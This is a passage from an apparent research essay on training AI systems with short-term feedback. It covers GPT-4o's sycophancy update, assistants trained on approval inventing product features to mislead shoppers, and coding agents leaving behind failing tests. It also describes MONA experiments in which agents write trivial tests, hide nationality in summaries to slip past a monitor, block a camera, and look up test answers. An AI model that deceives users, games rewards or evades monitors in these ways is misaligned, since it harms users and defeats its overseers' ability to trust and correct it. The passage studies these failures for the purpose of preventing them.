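Such reversals may be uncommon. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most thought that a change that helps in the short run seldom hurts in the long run. At Netflix, for example, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95% of 200 tests.

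The exceptions included changes to content quality, the category that flattery most resembles. For a random group of users, Facebook removed some quality filters, chiefly those against clickbait and pages stuffed with ads. After a month these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, viewing time was down 0.5% after three weeks but up after three months.

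### GPT-4o in April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered users and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

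OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Its longer account, from 2 May, gives more causes. The update combined several changes meant to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data, including an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. It thought the ratings had probably amplified the shift towards flattery, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies.

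OpenAI did not report retraining the model without the thumbs ratings, so its account doesn't show how much those ratings contributed to the flattery. The episode is also weak evidence about late harm, because the update was live for only a few days and people objected to what they could see immediately.

Before release, OpenAI's automated evaluations of the model looked good, and users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the release tests measured flattery. OpenAI followed the users' response and released the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, summarising a New York Times investigation, adds that this version won the A/B tests because people came back to it more often, and that the team responsible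 for the model's tone had warned against releasing it.

Afterwards OpenAI promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily in its feedback, to add tests for flattery, and to let behaviour problems block a release even when the A/B results are good. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), the company said it had changed how it uses feedback and was improving its measures of whether ChatGPT is useful over the long term, but it did not publish those measures.

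### Raising the rater's hopes

Foresight feedback has a weakness beyond leaving out the future. A rater who can't see the outcome has to rely on a forecast, and the reply under judgement may be the main source of that forecast. If people rate a reply by the benefit they expect from it, then

rating = actual benefit + (expected benefit − actual benefit)

and an assistant can earn a higher rating by increasing either part. It can give better advice, or it can make the rater more optimistic than the facts justify. The second is often easier.

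Consider a customer who needs a television with 8K resolution, in a shop where no television has it. Let a suitable purchase be worth 1, an unsuitable one −1 and no purchase 0:

| Reply | Rating at the time | Actual benefit | Rating after the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of them has 8K | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| This one has 8K (false) | +1 | −1 | −1 |

Training favours the lie if it uses the first column of numbers, and the truth if it uses the last. Training can reinforce the false reply as long as the assistant sometimes produces it, even if the assistant has no intention to deceive.

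The customer is satisfied because they wrongly expect a good result from the thing that will disappoint them. Smoking is different because the smoker's pleasure is real, even though the disease outweighs it.

Raters could protect themselves by distrusting cheerful answers, but they would then also mark down honest good news. Checking the facts works better when the rater can do it, but people often ask an assistant because they can't check the facts themselves.

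### A simulated shop

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether giving feedback after the outcome removes the incentive to mislead. In their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, raters see a simulated outcome before they give a rating. The paper appeared in the *Findings* of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2026.

The main setting was an online shop. In each conversation, a customer needed one feature, such as 8K resolution, and chose among three products or bought nothing. Only the assistant could see the table of product features, and some of its entries were blank. The researchers measured actual benefit on a scale like the one above. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying twice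 as much as necessary scored 0.5.

A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, simulated the outcome and chose the better of two conversations. It supplied 10,000 such comparisons for training. One set of assistants learned from choices made at the end of the conversation. Another learned from choices made after the simulated customer had bought something and found out whether it met the requirement. The researchers trained each kind of assistant with PPO, which uses a reward model, and with DPO, which adjusts the assistant directly from the comparisons. For the smaller of the two assistants they tested, Llama-2-7B, the results were as follows, with ratings rescaled to run from −1 to 1:

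| Training | When the rater judged | Average rating | Actual benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Before the outcome | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | After a simulated outcome | 0.41 | +0.18 |
| DPO | Before the outcome | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | After a simulated outcome | 0.35 | +0.18 |

An average benefit of −0.71 means that between 71% and 86% of the simulated customers bought something that lacked the one feature they needed. They would have been better off buying nothing. Yet the ratings were close to the maximum, and during training they rose while the benefit fell. The assistants invented features, or claimed that a product had a feature when its entry in the table was blank.

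Training on hindsight made the benefit positive, but +0.18 is still modest when a perfect purchase scores 1. Liang and colleagues found the same pattern in two other simulations, where the assistant recommended restaurants or online courses.

The misleading behavior also spread beyond shopping. Before any of this training, a Llama-3-8B assistant scored 57% on a test of spotting false statements in answers to questions. It scored 50% after training in the shop on immediate feedback, and 58% after training on hindsight instead.

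Hindsight feedback reflects only what the rater sees. In one example, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, but an assistant trained on hindsight feedback mentioned only the more expensive one. The customer bought it, found that the racks did adjust, and had no reason to complain. The purchase scored about 0.81 instead of 1 on the paper's measure, but the rating didn't reflect that loss because nobody told the customer about the cheaper model. Giving the rater full information about all the products narrowed the gap between ratings and benefit.

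### Two hundred shoppers

Language models did all the rating in that training, so the researchers also tried the finished assistants on people. They recruited 200 participants online and assigned each to one of ten shopping scenarios, with an assistant trained either on immediate feedback or on hindsight. Participants received a requirement, asked about features and prices, and decided whether to buy. They rated the service, and then those who had bought something learned whether it met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it, which gave a measure of regret:

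| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | +0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Developers could miss the problem because people were about equally happy with both assistants when the conversation ended, as the first row shows. Later ratings and actual benefit showed large gaps of about 0.8 standard deviations each, and neither gap is plausibly due to chance. For the assistant trained on immediate feedback, people's initial satisfaction did not correlate significantly with how much they benefited, though it did for the other assistant.

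These results are good evidence that training on approval can leave people worse off, because the two assistants differed in the feedback they learned from and the researchers assigned people to them at random. The results are weaker evidence about delay, because participants typically finished in about five minutes and the harm was late only in that it came after the first rating. Participants were also spending imaginary money to meet a requirement someone else had chosen, and they picked their questions from a short menu with answers generated in advance.

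The simulated raters may also judge differently from real people. In a separate study, Liang and colleagues asked 30 people about each of ten scenarios, and the language model's preference matched the majority's every time. But ten matches out of ten would still happen about one time in twenty if the true rate of agreement were only 74%. Real raters may be harder or easier to fool than the model when they have something of their own at stake.

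### What the theorem assumes

The paper backs its method with a mathematical result. A person's benefit is the return from what happens to them after the conversation, discounted by γ. The rater sees the first N steps of it. If the reward on any step always lies within a range of width R, then the comparison between two assistants based on those N steps differs from the full comparison by at most

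γ^(N+1) × R ÷ (1 − γ)

The proof adds up the largest rewards that could come after step N. The theorem assumes that the rater's probability of choosing one outcome over another depends on the difference in their value, so the rater rarely makes mistakes when the difference is clear. As N grows, the rater's choices become as good as those of someone who could see the whole future. Ordinary RLHF corresponds to N = 0.

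How large N must be depends on γ. If a step is a day, γ is 0.99 and R is 1, the greatest possible difference is 100. The error could still be as large as 73 after 30 days and 2.5 after a year, but it would be less than 0.002 after three years.

However, the guarantee comes from discounting. At this γ, a disease that arrives in thirty years has a weight of about 10^−48, so by the theorem's measure, a rater who never sees it has missed almost nothing. For someone who doesn't discount, γ is 1 and the formula gives no limit on the error. The theorem therefore covers harms that are late compared with a conversation, but not harms so late that the person's own discounting gives them almost no weight. It also concerns only the quality of the feedback, and does not prove that an assistant trained on it will behave well.

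The outcomes are simulated, and the simulator may be wrong. Liang and colleagues argue that this matters less than one might expect as long as the simulator doesn't see the conversation, because the assistant can then no longer gain by making the forecast rosier. To test this, they replaced the 70-billion-parameter simulator with the assistant's own, much weaker model. With PPO, the actual benefit fell only from 0.18 to 0.12.

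An independent simulator can still miss some harms, though. If it never predicts that a certain supplement damages the liver, an assistant that recommends the supplement will keep getting good ratings. The assistant can't cause such errors by what it writes, but training can still lead it to recommend products whose harms the simulator misses. The researchers expect that a single query to a simulator won't be enough for harms that develop through many stages.

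### Do approved replies harm people later?

Some researchers think that this kind of training is doing slow damage on a large scale. In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, a paper from Google, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) argue that developers wrongly treat what people prefer in the moment as a guide to what will be good for them. They list possible long-term harms to people's thinking, relationships, emotional life and sense of agency. In *Position*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) want companies to offer an optional mode that aims at long-term well-being. It would measure things like regret and progress towards goals, and users could ask it to challenge them instead of simply doing what they say.

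Anderson and colleagues describe the difficulty as one of credit assignment, because benefits to a person's life come late and depend on many things. But platforms rarely find out what happened after a conversation, as the paper also says, so for now the reward mostly leaves out the harm. Credit assignment would become the main obstacle if companies collected data on those outcomes.

To show that training on immediate approval causes real harm, one would need evidence that it changes how assistants reply, that those replies make people worse off, and that the damage lasts or grows. The evidence is good for the first claim, fair for the second and poor for the third.

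Like *RLHS*, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, 2024) examines how assistants reply. In the study, people checked a model's answers under time pressure. RLHF did not make the model more accurate, but people accepted its wrong answers more often afterward, by 24 percentage points for questions about long texts and 18 for programming problems.

The best evidence on the effect of flattering replies comes from experiments by Myra Cheng and colleagues, which both position papers cite. They found that leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did. They then randomly assigned more than 1,600 people to read replies from, or talk with, a flattering or a less flattering model about a personal conflict. Those who got flattery became more certain that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also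 rated the flattering replies as better and were more willing to use that model again, so training on their ratings would have favoured flattery. But the experiments measured people's intentions just afterwards, and nobody knows how many of those relationships suffered.

Studies that last longer have mostly not tested flattery. Lennart Luettgau and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 2,302 people in Britain, some of whom spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o. About three-quarters of them later said they had followed its advice. After two to three weeks, their well-being was no different from that of people who had only chatted casually with it. Anderson and colleagues cite this as evidence that assistants are not serving people well. But the trial also found no late harm, though it covered only a short period after a single conversation.

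In a study by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues (2025) followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it most ended up lonelier and more dependent on it. The researchers randomly assigned participants to text or voice and to different topics, but participants chose how long to chat, so loneliness may have led them to chat more. The study also had no comparison group that went without an assistant.

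Using a chat assistant can also cause harm that doesn't come from how developers trained it. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students different kinds of help with mathematics. Students with an ordinary chat assistant scored 48% higher on practice problems than students without one, but 17% lower on a later exam where nobody had help. Another group used an assistant that, instead of giving answers, gave hints prepared with teachers. These students did about as well on the exam as those who had never had an assistant. Both assistants ran on the same trained model, GPT-4, so the difference in exam scores came from their instructions.

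Denton and colleagues cite a year-long study in which cancer specialists' expertise gradually eroded as they worked with AI. The same caution applies to this study, because people who hand over a task can lose practice at it however the AI was trained. Denton and colleagues accept that training is not the only cause of the harms they list, but argue that training can make those harms worse.

According to The Decoder, the New York Times found nearly 50 people who had a mental health crisis during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. In some of these conversations the assistant had affirmed delusions, as one would expect if training had rewarded agreement. But among hundreds of millions of users, many will have a crisis in any given month, so a list of cases can't show how many would have happened anyway. Still, if the cases show that the assistant replied badly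 to someone in danger, that is reason enough to change its replies.

### Measuring return visits instead

A company that wants to look beyond immediate approval may start tracking whether people come back. OpenAI says it cares more about whether people got what they came for than about time spent or clicks. It says it also tracks whether they come back daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows that ChatGPT is useful. *RLHS* gives some support for that reasoning, since a shopper who had to return a television may not trust the same assistant again.

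Return visits are a poor measure of other harms. Someone who depends on an assistant, or prefers its company to that of less agreeable friends, returns every day. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* argues that choosing between versions by A/B test will favour models that keep their users, whether or not the models help them. The test is an outer loop around training, like the one that taught short-sighted learners to cooperate in Krueger and colleagues' experiments. It can reward a reply for what the user does next week, even though the reward used in training counted nothing that happened after the reply.

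The platforms in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop mostly meant business results by "long term". For ads, those results happened to align with users' interests, because annoyed users stopped clicking. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments the two conflicted, because people were more willing to reuse the model that made them less willing to repair a relationship.

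## Coding agents that inherit their own earlier changes

Technical debt is the extra work left for later by a change that meets today's need. Suppose a programmer needs a report in a new format by this afternoon, and copies an existing function instead of extending it. The report goes out on time, but anyone who later fixes a bug in one copy has to remember to fix the other. The hour it would take to merge the copies is the principal, and the extra work at each later fix is the interest.

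Human programmers often leave debts like this. Coding agents can now accumulate their own, because people increasingly ask the same agent to make a series of changes to the same repository (the store of a project's code and its history), with each change building on the one before.

### Why a passing score leaves out the debt

Developers often train coding agents on one task at a time. In *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026), an episode is one reported problem in one fixed version of a repository. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published training recipe, gives a reward of 1 if all the task's tests pass at the end and 0 otherwise. Tests are short programs that check whether code does what it should. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CodeLift*, call this all-or-nothing reward a standard recipe.

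Suppose two changes both pass, but an agent completes the next task 50% of the time after the first change and 45% of the time after the second. Over both tasks, without discounting, the changes are worth 1.50 and 1.45. Training counts only the first task, so both changes score 1. The next episode starts from a fresh copy of a repository, so the model never has to work with the code it left behind.

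The tests catch some changes that would cause harm later. The training tasks in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) include one group of tests for the new behaviour and another for existing behaviour that must keep working. An agent that breaks a tested feature therefore loses its reward immediately, but its reward doesn't fall if it writes tangled or duplicated code that passes both groups.

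### SWE-Maintain

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, measured how much worse coding agents perform when they build on their own earlier changes. Their benchmark, SWE-Maintain, contains 100 sequences of three maintenance tasks from the histories of 50 Python projects. For each task after the first, an agent makes two attempts, one starting from the developers' code and one from its own. The instructions, time limits and hidden tests are the same both times. Every task begins in a new session, so only the repository carries over. The researchers replayed the developers' changes in order and kept a sequence only if earlier tests still passed, except for tests of behaviour that the developers later changed on purpose.

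The experiment tested five coding systems, including Claude Code and OpenHands, each with two models, GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Over 1,996 pairs of runs, agents solved the later task 5.6 percentage points less often when they started from their own earlier code than in the paired run (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 7.2). All ten combinations of system and model did worse from their own code. On the first task, where both runs start from identical code, the own-code runs did 1.8 points better, so chance differences between runs don't explain the loss. The gap grew from 4.0 points on the second task to 7.2 on the third.

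It widened to 14.0 points when success also required every earlier test to pass:

| State of the agent's own starting code | Pairs of runs | Success from developers' code | Success from agent's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% |
| Some earlier tests already fail | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| All earlier tests pass | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% |
| All pass, and the next task is not already done | 619 | 54.3% | 57.0% |

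Two-thirds of the repositories that agents inherited from themselves already failed earlier tests. The 1.9% success rate in that row is low partly by definition, because an agent counts as successful only if it also repairs the old failure, which nobody asks it to do. But agents also succeeded 7.6 points less often in these repositories when only the new task was counted.

The disadvantage disappeared when the inherited code passed its tests. In the last row, the agents did 2.7 points better starting from their own code. The interval runs from −0.5 to +6.1, so a loss of more than half a point is unlikely. Pan and colleagues conclude that the debt consists mainly of tests the agents left failing, and that their code is otherwise no harder to build on.

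Much of this loss comes from earlier changes that failed at their own task, which isn't technical debt in the strict sense. In sequences where the agents built on their own changes, they solved the first task only 43% of the time on average, so about 57% of second tasks started from a failed first one. A reward for the first task would have been 0 in those cases, so penalising the failure doesn't require a longer episode.

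About a quarter of the agents' successful changes also broke a test that had passed before. Starting from the developers' code, which passed all the earlier tests, the agents solved about 46% of later tasks, but only 34% without breaking an earlier test. The agents could not see those tests, though. In an ordinary project, many such tests would be in the repository, where an agent could run them before finishing.

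### A failure carried forward, and a success that failed later

One sequence comes from python_unidiff, a library that reads files listing the differences between two versions of a text. Claude Code, running DeepSeek-V4-Flash, first had to add a function that reads such a list from a string. The developers had wrapped the string so the library could read it like an open file. The agent instead split the string into lines, which dropped the newline at the end of each one, and its change failed the hidden tests.

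The next task was to let another part of the library accept strings too. The agent wrapped the string and passed when it started from the developers' code, but when it started from its own code, it copied the line-splitting approach it had used before and failed for the same reason.

In a second sequence, the first task was to make parse_crontab, a library that interprets schedules, work under Python 3, which no longer has a function called xrange. The developers defined xrange once for the whole file as another name for its replacement. The agent rewrote only the lines that the task exercised. Both versions passed the tests for this task and the next one. Commits from the project's history then added code that used xrange. When the agent was given the third task, accepting Sunday as the end of a range of weekdays, 8 of 10 tests failed, in code unrelated to that task.

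A single-task reward misses this delayed harm because the agent would have collected its reward twice before anything went wrong. It is less clear that the agent was careless, because the later code assumed the developers' definition, and people adding to the agent's version would probably have noticed that the name was missing.

### Can code that passes still be harder to build on?

In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) conclude that it is, which conflicts with SWE-Maintain. They removed the bodies of working functions from existing projects and had an agent rewrite them. They kept only versions that passed the tests of the original behaviour and had not already solved the next task. The agent then attempted that task starting from its own functions and, separately, from the human originals.

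Agents did worse when they started from agent-written code than from human-written code in 12 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. The largest drop was 13.1 points, for GLM 4.7 on a benchmark of long changes to professional software. Across the tasks that all four models attempted, the average drop was about 5.5 points. In 454 cases, only one of the two starting points led to success, and in 64% of those it was the human-written code.

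Several differences between the studies could explain the conflict. Patel and colleagues made the second task depend on the rewritten functions, whereas 55 of the 200 later tasks in SWE-Maintain did not depend on the earlier ones. The SWE-Maintain projects are also small, with a median of 1,744 lines of Python, and the developers' changes were usually short. Finally, Patel and colleagues used older models, such as Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, and newer models may write code that is easier to extend.

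A model may also find the human code easier because it saw that code, and the developers' later fix, during pretraining. Pan and colleagues argue against this explanation for their own study because familiarity would have favoured the developers' code even when the agent's code passed its tests, and they found no such advantage.

Common measures of code quality predicted little in either study. Patel and colleagues found that complexity and length mostly failed to predict which tasks would go wrong, and that changes in how the code checked its inputs and handled errors were better predictors. Pan and colleagues tested six properties of the agents' changes and found none that predicted trouble on the next task, though they had only 36 such cases. For now, the safest reading is that agent code that passes its tests lowers later scores only slightly in small projects but may lower them by several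 points in large ones.

### Longer histories and slower damage

*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on sequences longer than three tasks, giving them between 9 and 23 larger tasks in each of seven open-source projects. Scores were above 80% when every task started from the developers' code, but no higher than 38.03% when agents built on their own work. On the machine-learning library scikit-learn, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell from 93.2% to 21.1%.

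These scores fall quickly because they combine the share of new tests that pass with a penalty for old tests that break. An average task has about 17 new tests and 6,218 old ones. A change that passes all 17 new tests but breaks 17 old ones, fewer than 0.3% of them, scores about 68%. A low score therefore doesn't mean most of the software has stopped working.

As in SWE-Maintain, the main problem was damage to existing behaviour. Agents kept adding features at a fairly steady rate but broke existing behaviour faster than they repaired it. The experiment doesn't separate this damage from the effect of code that passes its tests but is awkward to extend. Its models date from early 2026 or before, though SWE-Maintain found the same kind of loss with newer models.

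Duplicated code is a slower form of technical debt, because a copy does no harm until somebody updates only one version. In *More Code, Less Reuse*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how closely new functions in each pull request, a proposed change that reviewers can accept or reject, resembled existing functions in meaning. The average was 0.2867 for agents and 0.1532 for humans, on a scale where 1 is the closest match. Reviewers nevertheless reacted to the agents' proposals with slightly less anger and disgust than to the humans'.

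The redundancy figures come from one project, crewAI, where agents and humans may have taken on different work. Huang and colleagues didn't track whether the copies caused bugs.

Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026), in *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, studied outdated notes that tell agents how to work on a project. They took three real instructions that had become wrong when the code changed, and compared runs with the wrong instruction, a corrected one and none. Two Claude models fixed the bug in 724 of 732 runs. When the wrong instruction was a test command, Claude Sonnet 5.5 typically made about eight tool calls per run instead of six. The researchers could not detect any overall extra work in the other cases.

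The wrong test command pointed to a folder that no longer existed, so it ran no tests, but the agents had filtered its output in a way that made the computer report success. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with this instruction, the first check after the fix tested nothing. The agents nearly always recovered, but no run corrected the instruction file, so the next session would face the same problem. The maintainers had introduced the error, and nobody had asked the agents to correct it.

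Here the debt increased the effort agents needed but didn't change their success rate. In SWE-Maintain, agents succeeded less often when they started from their own code, but used only about 3% more tokens on the tasks they solved from both starting points. An agent can easily search for a missing folder once it notices the folder is missing, but it may get no warning from code that runs and gives the wrong answer.

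The most relevant evidence on human teams comes from the restricted preview of GitHub Copilot in June 2021, when it officially supported only five programming languages. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa and colleagues, 2025) compared Microsoft-owned projects in those languages with projects in others, before and after the launch. Proposed changes needed 2.4% more rework. The most active developers reviewed 6.5% more proposals and made 19% fewer code submissions of their own.

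Xu and colleagues treat the rework as a sign of technical debt. But it happened before the project accepted the code, so reviewers may have prevented some of that debt. Also, Copilot in 2021 only suggested code to a human programmer, whereas agents now carry out whole tasks. The study shows who may have to do the work that extra code creates, but it gives little evidence about how agents' changes affect a project over several years.

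There is no direct comparison of project histories yet. *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (Coppola, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) is a plan for one, with hypotheses but no results. Agents would redo fixes that humans made before 2021, and the researchers would add up the differences in code quality over successive releases. Because each fix would start from the human code, the results would not show what happens when an agent builds on its own mistakes.

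### Do short training episodes cause the damage?

None of these studies shows that reinforcement learners give too little weight to harm that comes late. Researchers would have to vary how models are trained to show this, but these studies compare finished tools or the code those tools produced.

The agents' limited skill explains much of the loss in SWE-Maintain, because so many later tasks began with a failed earlier one. Missing information explains some of the rest. The agents could not see the earlier tests, and in the study of stale instructions they received only a bug report.

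Chapados, Gagné and Dziri (2026) give some support to the second explanation in *Metrics-in-the-Loop*. During a run, they sent the agent short messages naming any function it had changed whose complexity exceeded a limit. With these reminders and no retraining, the models produced code that had less of its complexity concentrated in a few places and was no less correct. This also fits the idea that training had left the models indifferent to complexity until somebody mentioned it. If complexity doesn't predict failure on the next task, as Patel and colleagues found, simpler code may not make that task easier.

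Huang and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that training on human approval may produce code that looks better to reviewers than it is. The 2021 version of Copilot came before agents trained on whether tests pass, so that kind of training can't have caused the extra rework in that study.

Short episodes could still contribute if shortcuts pass more often than tidy changes, for example because shortcuts are more likely to be finished before the limit. If both pass equally often, the reward favors neither. A good test would be to train two copies of one model on the same projects, scoring one copy on each task alone and the other on the following task as well. If both copies then worked through new sequences with the old tests available to run, a difference in the damage they left would be hard to attribute to skill or instructions.

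### Rewarding better code, and training on what comes next

A simpler change is to keep the single task but reward better solutions more. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) points out that pass-or-fail rewards cannot distinguish better fixes from worse ones. In *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL* (2026), a second agent inspects and ranks the attempts that passed the tests. Training then shifts credit from the worse attempts to the better ones.

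Suppose four of eight attempts pass, and each attempt's credit is its score minus the group's average. Each passing attempt then gets +0.5. If the method halves the weight of the two messier passing attempts and then scales all four back to the same total, the tidy attempts get +0.67 each and the messy ones get +0.33 each, which is less credit but still positive.

The grader gives foresight feedback, because it scores the code before anyone has tried to extend it. If it gives higher scores to code that looks simple, the model will learn to write simple-looking code, whether or not that helps on the next task.

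A model rewarded only for code quality can score well without writing working code. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of methods for improving generated code, describes this problem in a system called REAL. When its developers rewarded quality alone, the model wrote empty code or comments, which contain nothing for the quality checks to flag. REAL therefore also rewards correctness, but its maintainability check is only a program that looks for mismatched data types. The reviewers found no well-documented study that had used a learned maintainability score as the reward and then measured the result with independent tools.

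*CoReMem* (2026) comes closer to training on a sequence of tasks. It carries both the repository and the agent's notes from one task to the next, and it values the notes by how useful they are on later tasks that the agent has not yet seen. The most valuable notes point to places in the code or to checks that the agent can run. The method improves the notes to save steps and tokens, so an agent could keep excellent notes while steadily making the repository worse.

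Scoring a change partly by success on the next task would make the reward reflect some of the technical debt the change creates, but the signal would be noisy. If agents complete about half of all next tasks, detecting a 5-percentage-point difference between two ways of writing a change at two standard errors takes about 800 runs of each, and every run would have to include a second task. A sequence of three tasks would have been long enough to penalise the crontab fix, but not a shortcut that causes trouble on the tenth task.

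## An agent kept short-sighted on purpose

Scoring a coding agent on the next task as well as the current one would give it a reason to leave good code behind. But this scoring would also reward the agent for anything else it did in the first task to raise its score on the second, such as weakening a test that its later code would have to pass. Some AI safety researchers therefore think a long horizon is itself a danger. They worry that an agent rewarded for distant outcomes will learn plans that its overseers, the people or programs that judge its work, don't understand.

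One example of such a plan comes from the board game Go, where in 2016 the program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that top players took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. The rules of Go settle who has won, so a baffling move that leads to victory is a good move. Most other tasks have a less reliable reward. If an agent earns a high reward on one of them through a plan nobody can follow, it may have found either a better method or a flaw in the reward. Exploiting such a flaw in a way the designer would not want is called reward hacking.

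*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) distinguishes hacks that take one step from hacks that take several. In a multi-step hack, the agent gets the reward only by combining two or more steps. Overseers find these harder to catch because an early step can interfere with how they judge a later one. Penalising the hacks they notice may only teach the agent to hide them. The researchers instead try to remove the agent's reason for learning such plans.

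### One step at a time

MONA stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. An ordinary reinforcement learner chooses its action at step t to maximise its expected return,

rₜ + γ rₜ₊₁ + γ² rₜ₊₂ + …

A MONA agent maximises only

rₜ + Aₜ

where Aₜ is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action helps or harms what comes later. After each action, the overseer makes this estimate without seeing where the action leads. Training adds it to the immediate reward and adjusts the agent using that sum alone, as though every step were a separate episode. This is the same as setting γ to 0 and putting all concern for the future into the reward.

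The overseer can look as far ahead as it likes. It could consult a prediction market, commission months of research or ask the agent to explain itself, but it must not base its approval on what the action actually caused. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah explain why in a blog post also called *MONA*. Ordinary training reinforces early actions that lead to later reward, whether or not anyone understands why they do, while a MONA agent learns an early action only if the overseer can see the point of it.

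The agent still gains by making its current action look good. But it gains nothing from setting up a trick that raises its reward at a later step, because training doesn't credit the earlier action with the later reward.

### Three tasks with a trick in them

The researchers tested this on three tasks, each built to contain a multi-step hack. In the first, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash read a programming problem, wrote ten tests for it and then wrote code that had to pass them. A second model scored the tests for correctness but not for how thoroughly they covered the problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learned to write correct but trivial tests that poor code could pass. It earned more reward than the MONA agent, but its code did worse on a thorough set of tests kept back for evaluation. The same rules determined both agents' rewards, and the agents differed only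 in whether the reward for the code could influence how they wrote the tests.

The second task concerned loan applications. The model summarised an application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The researchers arranged the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while income and expenses predicted it 70% of the time. The ordinary agent made nearly perfect decisions and almost never triggered the monitor. It had learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary, so that an English applicant got a more doubtful write-up than a Welsh one with identical finances. When the researchers switched the nationalities, its performance collapsed. The MONA agent got about 70% of decisions right, and switching the nationalities did not affect its performance.

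The third task was a small grid on which an agent earned a point for each box it pushed into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it saw a box go in, but the agent could block the camera with one box and then push in both. The researchers varied how many steps ahead the agent optimised. With accurate approval, an agent that optimised one step at a time pushed in a single box, as intended, while agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera. When the researchers added errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, though some horizons still gave good performance without hacking. They also started MONA training from an agent that always blocked the camera, and it learned to stop, so MONA does more than keep an agent from discovering the hack.

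In a variation on the loan task, a frozen copy of the model read the agent's summary and made the decision, and the agent's approval depended on whether that decision was right. The agent again learned to hide nationality in the summary's tone, because the frozen copy responded to it. Optimising one step at a time did not prevent the hack when approval depended on the action's outcome.

### What the agent gives up

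On the loan task, MONA lowered accuracy by about 30 percentage points, but only because the agent stopped using information it was supposed to ignore. On the programming task, it earned less reward but produced better code. These comparisons favour MONA because the researchers chose tasks where an agent trained the ordinary way learns to cheat. They don't show how much useful performance MONA would lose on a task with a sound reward, where an agent might find a good strategy, like AlphaGo's move, that an overseer would not approve.

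Farquhar and colleagues expect such losses. In early 2025 they advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, because they thought developers could still detect hacks and correct the reward. They made an exception for developers who could not tolerate even rare hidden failures and did not trust the monitor to catch them all.

How much performance the agent loses also depends on the overseer. In the grid experiments, the researchers calculated the approval from a policy that already did the task correctly, which nobody would have for a new problem. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) instead tried overseers that learned from examples. One classifier predicted whether an action would lead to the intended behaviour, another predicted whether it would lead to hacking, and the approval was the first prediction minus the second. The agent in the best run never hacked, but it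 did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% for the original MONA agent.

This is weak evidence either way. Heath mostly ran each version once and trained the agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original. An agent that nearly always fails has little opportunity to cheat. The second classifier also needed examples of hacking to learn from, but MONA is meant for cases where the overseer can't recognise hacking. Heath also confirms the original contrast, with hacking in 91.5% of cases under ordinary training and none under MONA, but those figures come from the first team's released data, not a new run.

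MONA does not prevent hacks that take a single step. In some runs of the programming task, the agent wrote code that looked up the expected answer to each test. MONA also does not guarantee that an agent will have no long-term plans. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah take seriously an objection they associate with the researcher Richard Ngo. On this objection, a capable agent might have goals of its own and choose an action now that commits its future self to them. One-step training would not reward such an action for its later effects, but it might still produce the kind of agent that takes it. Carlsmith's model that wants gold coins for all time is a similar case.

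### A late harm under MONA

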